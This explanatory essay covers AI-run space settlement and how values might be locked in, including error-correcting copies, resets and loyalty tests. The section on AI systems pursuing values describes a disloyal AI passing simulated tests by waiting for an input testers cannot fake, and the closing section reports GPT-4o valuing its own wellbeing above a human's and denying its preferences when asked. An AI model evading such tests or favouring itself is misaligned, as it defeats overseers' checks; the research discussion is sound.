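# Spreading human values through space expansion by advanced AI

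## How AI-run expansion could carry values into space

Space expansion by advanced AI is a possible future in which AI systems settle other star systems, and later other galaxies, with few or no humans aboard. Writers usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Whoever launched such a system could try to send values with it, such as equality and fairness. Open questions include whether those values would arrive intact, whether they would change afterwards, and whose values should be sent. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers have done most of the work on these questions, which concern events that may never happen. Some of their reasoning is calculation from known physics, but much of the rest is conjecture about how distant minds and societies would behave, and it deserves less trust.

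### Why the settlers are machines

Human bodies are heavy, short-lived and hard to keep alive between stars. A ship carrying several couples, life support, large databases and a factory could in principle found a colony and build more ships like itself. But it would weigh thousands of tons and accelerate poorly, as Armstrong and Sandberg point out in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), and its passengers would bring social problems.

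A self-copying probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The sender only has to provide a small machine, because everything else comes from the destination.

People could still follow, though perhaps as data. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the physicist S. Jay Olson writes that sending bodies between galaxies would take enormous resources, but he sees no great obstacle to sending the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds on arrival. A human brain is commonly estimated to hold hundreds of terabytes, and a gram of DNA can store about a thousand times as much. Some schemes still include crewed ships. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), self-copying probes go first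 and survey destinations for worldships, the large vessels that would carry passengers.

The probe also needs an AI on board to make decisions, because after a million years in flight it cannot get instructions from home on what to do about an asteroid of the wrong composition. AI adds little weight. According to the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams, miniaturisation should shrink an intelligent probe, some time well after this century, to the size of the tiny craft in the Breakthrough Starshot project.

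### The 2013 expansion plan

The most detailed version of the idea comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, and used a human launch as a worked example of what an alien civilisation could have done. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that humans will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, including self-copying, which bacteria do, and intelligence, which brains have. The second is that machines can take over any task that people can perform.

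The expansion first needs energy, so machines mine Mercury and turn it into thin solar collectors. These orbit the sun independently as a Dyson swarm and together catch much of its light. Work starts with one square kilometre of panels on the planet's surface. The collectors convert a third of the sunlight they capture into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy launches material into space. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, which then power more mining. Growth is exponential, so Mercury is used up in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the loss in the last four years. Half its mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the sun, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, or about half a millimetre of iron, which is ample for the collectors. The schedule depends much more on the feedback loop working at all than on any one input figure.

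The part of the payload that copies itself weighs 30 grams in the plan, including its AI and manipulator arms. This estimate is based on an analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weighs a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns. The plan's upper limit is a 500-ton replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions, with a copying time of 500 years.

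Fixed launchers such as coilguns, long barrels of electromagnets, then fire the probes, because a rocket would waste most of its energy moving its own fuel. Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy, unlike the settlers in earlier schemes, who hopped from star to star. Between galaxies, a longer trip requires little except more waiting, and a zigzag course would lose time while the expansion of space carried galaxies out of range.

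Slowing down is harder, because the probe has to bring its own brakes. The plan uses the relativistic rocket equation,

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)],

where Δv is the speed to shed, c the speed of light, I a measure of how much push the fuel gives (its specific impulse), and m₀ and m₁ the masses before and after the burn. The mass ratio sits inside a logarithm, so the fuel bill climbs exponentially with speed. To stop a 30-gram payload from 80 per cent of light speed, a fusion rocket needs a starting mass of 13.6 tonnes. From 99 per cent it needs 1.28 trillion kilograms. Each kind of rocket therefore gets its own practical speed.

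Dust is the other hazard. The plan assumes an unshielded probe that can survive a blast of 800 kilojoules, roughly that of a grenade. At 99 per cent of light speed, hitting a grain of one and a half billionths of a gram would release that much energy, so the plan calls for sending 40 probes to each galaxy to get one there. At the lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough.

| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket | No rocket |
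|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Mass of one probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies in range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Total energy, joules | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 9.05 × 10²⁸ |
| Launch time, 30-gram payload | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Launch time, 500-ton payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

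The six hours in the paper's title refer to the fusion case, in which probes reach 762 million galaxies. Launching them takes about as much energy as the sun puts out in one hour. It takes six hours because the swarm delivers a third of the sunlight and the launchers turn half of that into motion. Reaching 4.13 billion galaxies requires travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, with either antimatter rockets or no braking rockets at all. Probes without braking rockets rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which suits only the most distant targets.

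On arrival, a probe lands on an asteroid or planet, gathers sunlight, copies itself and builds its own Dyson swarm. It then launches a second generation of probes at the stars of its new galaxy, nearly all at once. Two or three generations of replicators would colonize almost every star within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg infer that with so few steps between the first culture and its last colony, the settlers' values have fewer chances to change.

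The energy figures follow correctly from the assumptions, but the authors worry about two of those assumptions, rocket efficiency and dust density. Any shortfall in efficiency, especially in the fission rocket, would cut braking power steeply. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with dust density. By the paper's formula, a tenfold increase in density would raise the number needed for the farthest galaxies from about 31 to hundreds of trillions. The authors concede that leaving the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way, would be problematic at that density. Dust is also thicker inside galaxies, so probes might have to launch from staging points thousands of light years outside the Milky Way.

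### Light delay and the reachable universe

Even a perfect probe would have a limited range, because nothing travels faster than light and the space between clusters of galaxies is expanding ever faster. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the farthest place that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach at 16.5 billion light years away, measured by where galaxies are now. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies visible today lie inside that boundary, and about three more pass beyond it each year. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same boundary as a redshift of about 1.8 and adds that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image have already crossed it. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a probe leaving now could ever reach, is smaller still because probes are slower than light.

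All of this depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits might not hold if that model is wrong.

There is a nearer boundary at half the distance, a little over 8 billion light years. Nothing that goes beyond it can come back, and no report from beyond it can arrive. Olson works out what this does to a settled region that grows outwards at a steady speed v, written as a fraction of light speed. The share of its final volume from which a new colony can still exchange n successive signals with home is

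1 / (1 + vn)³.

For a single signal and a speed close to that of light, the formula gives one eighth. The other seven eighths of the civilisation can never tell the home galaxy that it exists. At 26 per cent of light speed the silent part is still half. (Olson's v is a speed that the frontier keeps up, whereas a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. His 80 per cent frontier therefore gets to about 13 billion light years, against 7.6 billion for a probe launched at 80 per cent in the 2013 plan.)

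Within the Local Group, the problem is delay. Gravity holds the group together, so its members can communicate indefinitely, but Andromeda is about two and a half million light years away, so a question and its answer take five million years. For places outside the group, the expansion of the universe eventually ends contact permanently. Olson counts about 2,770 alternating messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the group, before this happens, and around 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster.

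Values meant to hold in colonies beyond contact have to be settled before launch. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think coordinating decisions made then could still hold after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions are self-enforcing. This is a conjecture, although the loss of contact has been calculated. According to Olson, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have no reason to settle regions that can never send anything back. Expansion would continue into such regions if each colony had its own reason to take the next galaxy, however much the colonies' values had changed.

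### Three ways a value can travel

People who support egalitarian values often want different things. Equal standing means that everyone has the same rights and the same say. Equal shares means that everyone gets the same amount of something, such as land or energy. Priority to the worse off means that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers often treat this as a separate view because it attaches no value to equality as such. Fairness usually means that the same rules bind everyone and nobody rigs them, which still allows very unequal outcomes, such as a fair lottery that gives everything to one winner.

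Suppose ten thousand settlers arrive at a new star, as rebuilt humans or as minds running on computers, and whoever sent them wanted equality there.

The makers of an AI that runs a colony might have made equality **the AI's own goal**. The AI then keeps looking for whoever is worst off and moving energy and help to them, even in situations its makers never imagined. Equality here means giving priority to the worse off. This approach depends entirely on the goal being the right one, because the AI would pursue a slightly wrong version just as persistently.

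Or they might have sent equality as **a rule enforced on the settlers**, for example that no settler may own another or take away another's vote. An AI enforcer would block those acts and otherwise leave people alone, so settlers would have equal standing, though some could still be billionaires. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes putting an enforcer of this general type in every settled star system. It would enforce a short universal code that protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. The code does not include equality, but a similar machine could enforce it.

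Or they might have fixed **a division of resources**. Each settler receives a ten-thousandth of the star's output on the first day and decides what to do with it. After a century of trade, gifts and bad luck, some could own a great deal and others nothing, without anyone having broken the founding terms. Proposals for equal shares of space resources mostly work this way.

These routes depend on one another. A share of a star is worth little unless something stops a neighbour from seizing it, so a division needs a rule and an enforcer. An enforcer light years from any court has to be a machine that keeps the goal of enforcing that rule. Whether an AI's goals remain stable therefore matters on every route, including those on which the AI has no view about equality.

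### Lock-in, drift and defence dominance

Value lock-in is a state in which some set of values continues to determine the future and can no longer be changed in practice. Value drift is change in the values of a person, society or AI system that its earlier self did not choose. A colony has drifted in this sense if it slides into slavery because slaveholding districts grew faster, but not if it debates slavery and abolishes it by a process its founders endorsed.

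Defence dominance means that holding a star system is much easier than conquering it. This affects both of the others, because a colony that nobody can conquer keeps its values or drifts from them without outside correction. Forethought worries that if defence is dominant, the rest of the universe may be unable to stop a colony that creates suffering on a vast scale.

There is little evidence that defenders would have the advantage in a conflict between stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on an online forum, argues that distance helps the defender, since an attacker has to project force across an enormous gap while the target has time to see it coming. Commenters disagreed over whether long-range lasers would upset this. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation can hold its volume against rivals, and say that their hypothesis fails if someone shows that settled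 regions cannot be protected reliably. Much else in the debate depends on defence dominance, which is best read as a conjecture.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* offers a test for whether sending a value into space accomplishes anything. It examines attempts to make what Tarsney calls a persistent difference. Such an attempt succeeds only if the better state tends to last once it exists and the worse state would also have lasted without intervention. For example, sending equality with the first probe would add only a few thousand years of equal standing if every colony would have adopted it within that time anyway, or if every colony would drift away from it just as quickly.

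### Whether settlement is feasible

The simplest objection to this subject is that interstellar settlement may never happen, or may be so far off that planning its values now is pointless. One commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* called such settlement "insanely difficult and resource intensive". The author largely agreed and relied instead on a handful of settlements inside the solar system.

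*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) holds that a fully robotic, independent self-copying factory is beyond current technology, and that perhaps only a civilisation that already had a Dyson sphere would ever build one. The 2013 plan needs the reverse order, with automated, self-expanding industry on Mercury before it can build its Dyson swarm. The 2021 design relies instead on astronauts on site or, on the moon, remote control from Earth, and neither would help in another galaxy.

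Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that any species clever enough to build self-replicating probes would decide they were too dangerous to build, as *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts. They reasoned that if the probes multiplied exponentially, the descendants of a single one could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies within two million years. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* describes a related worry, that imperfect copies might evolve to prey on one another, to which the usual answer is error correction.

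Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the argument from restraint works only if everyone refrains from expanding. A civilisation contains many groups, some wanting to spread and others to escape, and the energy available to each grows over time. Their engineering claims are more modest than their paper's title suggests. They expect self-copying machines and AI to become available over "the next few millennia", and say they know of no theoretical reason why the other technology needed could not follow.

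Settlement does not need such high speeds either. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) assumes probes that travel at 1 per cent of light speed, hop about 100 light years at a time and spend 1,000 years at each stop. The stops slow the frontier to ten elevenths of the probes' speed, so it would cross a disc 100,000 light years wide in about eleven million years, a short time compared with the age of the galaxy.

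These replies are stronger against the claim that settlement is impossible than against the claim that it is far off. A superintelligence might greatly shorten the engineering work, but that too is conjecture, and the energy calculations don't show when settlement could happen. On AI, Forethought wrote in August 2026 that the perfect reliability its enforcers would need "is not achievable today". On spaceflight, Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) described self-copying probes as far beyond present capability and noted that the simplest bacterium can grow, unlike any machine people know how to build.

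A long delay before settling space would only slightly reduce what is at stake. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that the expansion of the universe removes about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year, so a delay of a million years would lose roughly a fiftieth of one per cent. Delay matters more to whether anyone alive now can influence the outcome, since a value chosen today would have to survive on Earth until the launch. Some of the question of which values last would remain even if humanity never left Earth. Tarsney models both an Earth-bound future and a star-settling one, and notes that human civilisation could last some 500 million years on Earth before the sun makes the planet too hot for complex life.

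## Keeping a value fixed for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the fullest argument that a value could last for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but does not require superintelligence. The paper argues that, with AGI, people could record a complicated set of values without loss and build an institution of AI systems that faithfully pursued them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

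This claim is about what people could do. The philosopher William MacAskill has addressed what they will do, arguing that lasting path-dependence is likely soon. The physicist Jess Riedel had already argued in *Value lock-in notes* (2021) that an AGI with stable goals could fix them permanently. In the later paper, Finnveden and colleagues are confident that values could be stored and the institution defended, but less sure that its AI systems would keep the intended goals.

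Rulers have tried to make their regimes permanent before and failed. Hitler wanted his empire to last a thousand years, but other states destroyed it after twelve. Other regimes changed when the leader died and the successor had different ideas, or when the army changed sides. New technology has shifted values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, which probably made them less egalitarian. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. AI systems need not age, and AI soldiers that shared the regime's goals would not mutiny. A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. The failures of human regimes are therefore only weak evidence that automated ones would fail.

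### Storing a value as a mind

A written text preserves a value only as far as its writers spelled it out. Nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they had never heard of. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the value in a mind instead. This could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working copy of a person's brain in software, or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing with the founders how they would apply a principle in unusual cases. Later generations could start the mind up and ask it, for example, how a principle of equal standing applies to a case the founders' written text doesn't cover.

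Emulations have drawbacks as a way to keep a value fixed. People want many things for themselves, so two copies of one founder might come into conflict as each pursues its own happiness. People's values also change with age, hunger and social pressure. One forecast is that purpose-built AGI will arrive before emulations and give its makers more control over its goals.

Some values may not be suited to lock-in. A value may rule out its own lock-in, or require a way of making decisions that cannot stay stable for long. Equal standing could be an example, since it is hard to give everyone the same say and also ensure that they never vote to end that equality.

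### Copies that correct one another

A mind in software is a long string of ones and zeros, and cosmic rays or failing hardware will flip some of them. An institution can repair this damage by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and resetting any that differ from the majority. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies, and more efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage. Calculations also need protection, because an error in one step can corrupt the next. The institution could run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

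An invented example shows how far this goes. A colony keeps five copies of its founding mind at separate sites. Each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of becoming corrupt, independently of the others, and once a year machines compare all five and repair the damage. The colony loses the original only if at least three copies go bad between two comparisons. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the yearly chance is about

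10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷.

The majority fails about once in 10¹⁷ years, so the chance of a failure over a billion years is about one in a hundred million. A single copy would fail a thousand times on average over the same period.

Now add a fault that changes all five copies in the same way, such as a mistaken update that reaches every site, with a yearly chance of one in a billion. The comparison finds nothing wrong, because the copies still agree. The chance of at least one such fault in a billion years is

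1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the original within a billion years |
|---|---|
| One copy | Practically certain |
| Three copies, yearly comparison | 0.3% |
| Five copies, yearly comparison | 1 in 100 million |
| Five copies, comparison every ten years | 1 in a million |
| Five copies, comparison every thousand years | 1% |
| Five copies, yearly comparison, with the shared fault | 63% |
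| Seven copies, yearly comparison, with the shared fault | 63% |

Light delay limits how often distant sites can compare their copies. Sites around neighbouring stars could do so about every ten years, which is often enough. A comparison between the Milky Way and Andromeda would take so long that nearly every copy would be corrupt before it was complete, so each galaxy would need its own set of copies.

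Finnveden did a similar calculation with a real error rate after a commenter called trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would need to survive a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of any error. The question came up on the online forum where Finnveden and colleagues posted their summary. Finnveden used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory that someone had posted online, about 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits per day, and assumed a daily vote among the copies of each bit. A single uncopied bit would have a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting that long. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors, but with five it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping backups at five sites, in case of earthquakes and careless deletion, would bring the total to 25 petabytes.

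This calculation assumes a civilisation that supplies power and replaces worn-out hardware, since a disk left untouched for a billion years will decay whatever error-correcting code it uses. It also assumes that errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues think this is fair for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys all of a computer's bits together. Spreading the copies over a planet, and later over several stars, protects against meteors but not against a design flaw that every site shares, and nobody knows how often such flaws would occur. The risk in the example would fall to 1 per cent only if shared faults occurred less than once in a hundred billion years.

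### AI systems that pursue the value

A perfect record has no effect unless something acts on it, so the institution needs AI systems that have the intended goals. Getting an AI to have them is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution that already dominated the world could ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and very expensive to check. They would also only have to roughly match the founders' values. An AI that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction can handle some borderline cases differently from its makers and still do its job. A rough match would be enough for a ban on slavery too, but not for an open-ended goal such as helping the worst off, where a small error matters much more.

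Even a well-made AI has to keep learning to run a colony, and what it learns can change its values. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the machine processes its data correctly. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which learning can change. AGI might hold its values the same way.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore rely on the institution to catch changes in individual systems. For a difficult decision, it could start a fresh copy from the archive, which has had no chance to drift, and tell that copy only what it needs to know. It could frequently reset routine workers to a tested state. In jobs that need years of accumulated knowledge, copies with less exposure could supervise the experienced systems and block anything catastrophic. If drift were random, a vote among many systems with different histories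 would cancel it out.

Loyalty tests would back this up. Testers could place a copy of the system in a simulated crisis and see what it does. Because the testers are as capable as the system, they should notice any clue that would give the simulation away. A disloyal AI could still behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check and extremely hard to find. To close this loophole, the institution could supervise a system whenever such an input appeared, or read the system's internal workings directly. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually build AGI transparent enough to be read this way.

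This is all conjecture about future engineering. Researchers have begun to test whether current models keep their goals, but nobody has built anything like the institution the argument depends on.

### One record, several readings

Suppose the founders of a colony stored the instruction "treat people fairly", and it is still intact ten thousand years later. In the week before an election, a settler who lives as software makes a thousand copies of herself. All 1,001 of them remember growing up in the colony and want to vote, but the instruction doesn't specify whether fairness requires giving each of them a vote.

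A stored commitment to fairness could be read as supporting several different policies toward a settler who makes a thousand copies of himself. If fairness means equal standing and each copy is a person, each gets a vote, and whoever can afford the computing power to make the most copies wins elections. The colony could instead give the whole group one vote, but a century later the copies would have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would still have only about a thousandth of a citizen's say. Equal shares of energy raise the same problem, because the group gets either a thousand shares or one. If fairness means priority to the worse off, anyone who makes a thousand poor copies creates a thousand strong claims on everybody else. A ban on copying would avoid the problem, though some settlers may see copying as their way of having children.

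Finnveden and colleagues would put such a case to the archived mind, which holds far more information about what the founders meant than the words do. If the founders never thought about copies, the mind has to extend their view, and its answer may depend on how someone describes the case. It may take the copies for a fraud if it first hears about the election, but for citizens if it first hears about their century of separate lives. They suggest starting several copies of the archived mind, informing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to inform the others, and having them all discuss the answer. Lasting disagreement would be a warning sign, as would an answer that less-informed copies strongly rejected.

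That would remove the effect of chance differences in briefing. Error correction in the earlier sense restores a damaged bit to its original value. Where the founders had no view, there is no original to restore, so a majority of archived minds is making new policy. All those minds also come from one source and would share its blind spots. Two colonies with identical archives might rule differently on their first case about copies and then build centuries of law on those rulings.

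The concepts inside a goal can shift as well. Finnveden and colleagues point out that most goals depend on the AI's other ideas about the world, and that nobody knows what happens to a goal when one of those ideas changes. "Person" is one such idea. A very conservative institution could keep its AI systems away from troublesome cases and accept a poor but safe rule, such as a ban on all copying. This would help keep the goal stable, but it would prevent settlers from copying themselves if they wanted to.

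### Disasters and rivals

Natural disasters are a minor threat in this argument. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate from Ord's *The precipice* that puts natural existential risk at about one in 10,000 this century. Much of that risk comes from large asteroid impacts and eruptions, which would kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The sun will eventually destroy life on Earth, but a few million years should be ample time to reach other stars.

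A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could stay in a handful of neighbouring star systems, where messages take a few years, but one that settled many galaxies would lose contact with most of itself. The authors think lock-in could survive even so, if every expedition carried the same stable values. If two branches met after developing different methods, they could settle their differences by a rule both had carried from the start. Colonies beyond the communication boundary that Olson calculated would never meet, so nobody would correct the differences between them.

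Rivals are harder to deal with. Finnveden and colleagues make the large additional assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power and can produce any number of loyal AI systems. It could then afford to have one AI watch each person. In 2022, eight powerful AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues expect that price to fall a long way. They doubt the institution would need this much surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for space without permission. Anyone who escaped could found a civilisation strong enough to come back as a threat. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised power.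 They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than the institution at first contact, but they expect that contact to be billions of years away.

Egalitarians may not want their value kept in this way. The paper notes that an institution can put down every revolt and still let people change the system by voting. But it also describes an institution that aims to hold power, do what its people wish and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of those aims. If it puts holding power first, people in that colony lose their equal standing, even though its founding record is perfectly preserved.

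### Whether competition makes lock-in too expensive

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in a series of essays about this century that whoever ran the expansion into space might determine the settlers' values for billions of years. He imagined people living as software in a virtual environment that went back to an earlier state whenever some protected feature, such as who held power, was about to change. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he names this kind of lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of the series.

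The economist Robin Hanson objected that this would cost too much. In *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021), he expects emulated people to do almost all the work in such a world, including maintaining the computers they run on. Most would have to work most of the time just to pay for their existence. A society that spent its computing power on idle people in a fixed setting would lose to societies that used it for work. Resetting a working society would also be ruinous, because copies from generations back would only know how to do the jobs of their own time. Spies and censorship would add to the cost. Rulers could still keep things that hardly affect output from changing, such as the colour of the virtual wallpaper.

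Hanson does worry about two exceptions: a world government with no outside competitors, and a place where defence is so much easier than attack that rulers can ignore outsiders. Karnofsky replied in the comments that under such conditions, settlements with a reset would worry him far more than anything today's technology allows. A reset could restore everyone's mind to an earlier state while keeping the results of research, so less would be lost each time.

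By November 2021, Karnofsky considered competition between societies the cause of change most likely to survive. He thought advanced technology could weaken the others, such as death, the turnover of generations and the limited reach of governments. On error correction, he relied on Riedel's notes. Competition might end if the first society with advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to centuries, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. If competition continued, the most productive and aggressive digital beings might fill most of the galaxy, which would also be predictable in a sense. He thought the future might instead stay open to change, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way, and said he was far from confident in his thinking on the subject.

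He also argued that lock-in becomes more likely over time. A society that has not locked in its values keeps getting new chances to do so, and a few years under a society that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues make much the same argument. But it works only if societies almost never leave the locked-in state, which is the point in dispute. In the five-copy example, the shared fault gives a better than even chance of leaving within a billion years.

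Hanson's criticism shows how heavily the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on assuming a dominant institution, but does not refute it, because such an institution is one of his exceptions. A colony with rivals would probably still have the resources to preserve the record. When trammell asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for spare copies would fall behind its competitors, Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but thought that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would be a small burden. Acting on the value could be a much greater handicap than preserving the record, because a colony that shares its energy equally has less left for growth and weapons than a neighbour that puts everything into both.

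### Whether learning systems would keep their goals

On the forum, Wei Dai gave an example of a locked-in value going wrong without anyone changing it. A civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a new kind of matter that would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument is mistaken, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, so they accept it and start making something other than pleasure. This is another shared fault, so having copies check the argument doesn't catch the mistake. An egalitarian colony could go wrong in the same way if its AI systems accepted a bad argument that copies, or some other group, are not people.

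Finnveden broadly agreed. He said it was an open question how reliable a civilisation's thinking would be if it kept examining its values, though it could repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. He guessed that competent civilisations that aimed at correctness would probably succeed. Those that wanted stability above all else could give most of their AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering and allow none to do anything that looked like philosophy, though he said this seemed a bad idea. Dai doubted that a civilisation could stop philosophy and keep technology, because new technology raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely, as in the case of the copied voter.

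Riedel reminded Dai that the paper mostly argues that lock-in is feasible and leaves aside whether it is desirable or likely. Dai answered that if the only method that works throws away 99 per cent of what the universe could have been worth, that is more important to know than the fact that it works. This complaint is fair, because Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation, and few people who want to spread equality through space would settle for that.

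Continued reflection could also end in agreement. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions willing to think hard about ethics might all come to act similarly, whatever values they started with, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. Their claim that people could lock in many different values would then hold only for institutions that refused to think about some questions. If thoughtful colonies all converged, sending the value of equality with the first probe would fail Tarsney's test.

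Jim Buhler asked about AI systems whose goals are stored in a separate part of the program. If such a system could learn without changing its goals, lock-in would be the default, and preventing drift would not require an elaborate institution. Finnveden agreed that storing enough copies of the file of values would then preserve the system's goals. He had written mostly with systems in mind whose values and learning are mixed together. One of the main cruxes is therefore which kind of AGI people will build.

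Another commenter, Michael Plant, thought the paper's argument conflicted with the common warning that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that pessimists mostly doubt that people will solve the problem in time, not that it is solvable. If they are right about the timing, the paper predicts that AI systems with unintended goals will rule the world, and the values that spread through space would probably not be the ones the founders intended.

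The paper estimates that an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but acknowledges that not every possible source of drift can be identified or ruled out. Setting aside aliens, it also rates it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and says its arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent. These are personal judgements, unlike the storage figures, which follow from stated error rates.

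Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts the argument about error correction and looks for ways to weaken that correction so that a bad lock-in could end. One proposal is to add random noise to an AI's internal settings while it runs. This would weaken its control over society, but would probably make it worse at everything else too. The group also proposes AI systems that stop working after a set time, or that restart regularly and give up control during the restart. Finnveden and colleagues recommend regular resets for the opposite purpose, to keep an AI loyal. A reset preserves the lock-in if the AI returns to its founding values and other loyal copies hold power while it is down. If people can step in during that gap, they have a chance to end the lock-in. Formation Research expects a built-in restart to fail if the AI can redesign itself, and intends its proposals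 for systems of roughly human ability, not for a superintelligence.

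## What tests on current AI models show

The schemes for keeping a value fixed work only if the AI systems hold the right value to begin with. Nobody can test a superintelligence, so researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns its behavior from an enormous body of text, and its developers then train it further to be helpful and harmless. This training can give a model relative values for lives in different countries, even though its developers do not specify any.

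### How GPT-4o weighed lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. One question offered a choice between saving a child from terminal illness and saving an OpenAI model from deletion, and the model could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the models chose each option.

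They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ converts the gap into a probability with the usual bell curve, so that equal averages give 50 per cent. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are consistent. The largest models came close to this. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples.

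The researchers varied the number of human lives, N, and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a · ln N + b, for each country. Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country with the same utility as one life in another. If a model valued everyone equally, the rates would all be one to one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

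The fitted curve gives lives unequal weight even within one country. Utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so each additional life adds less than the one before, and going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

### Whether the wording decides the answer

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether these figures reflect something stable in the model or just the way the questions are put. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs. The order of the options did matter in close cases, where GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". The researchers interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to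 choose. In support of this, they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting choices that had not been used to fit them.

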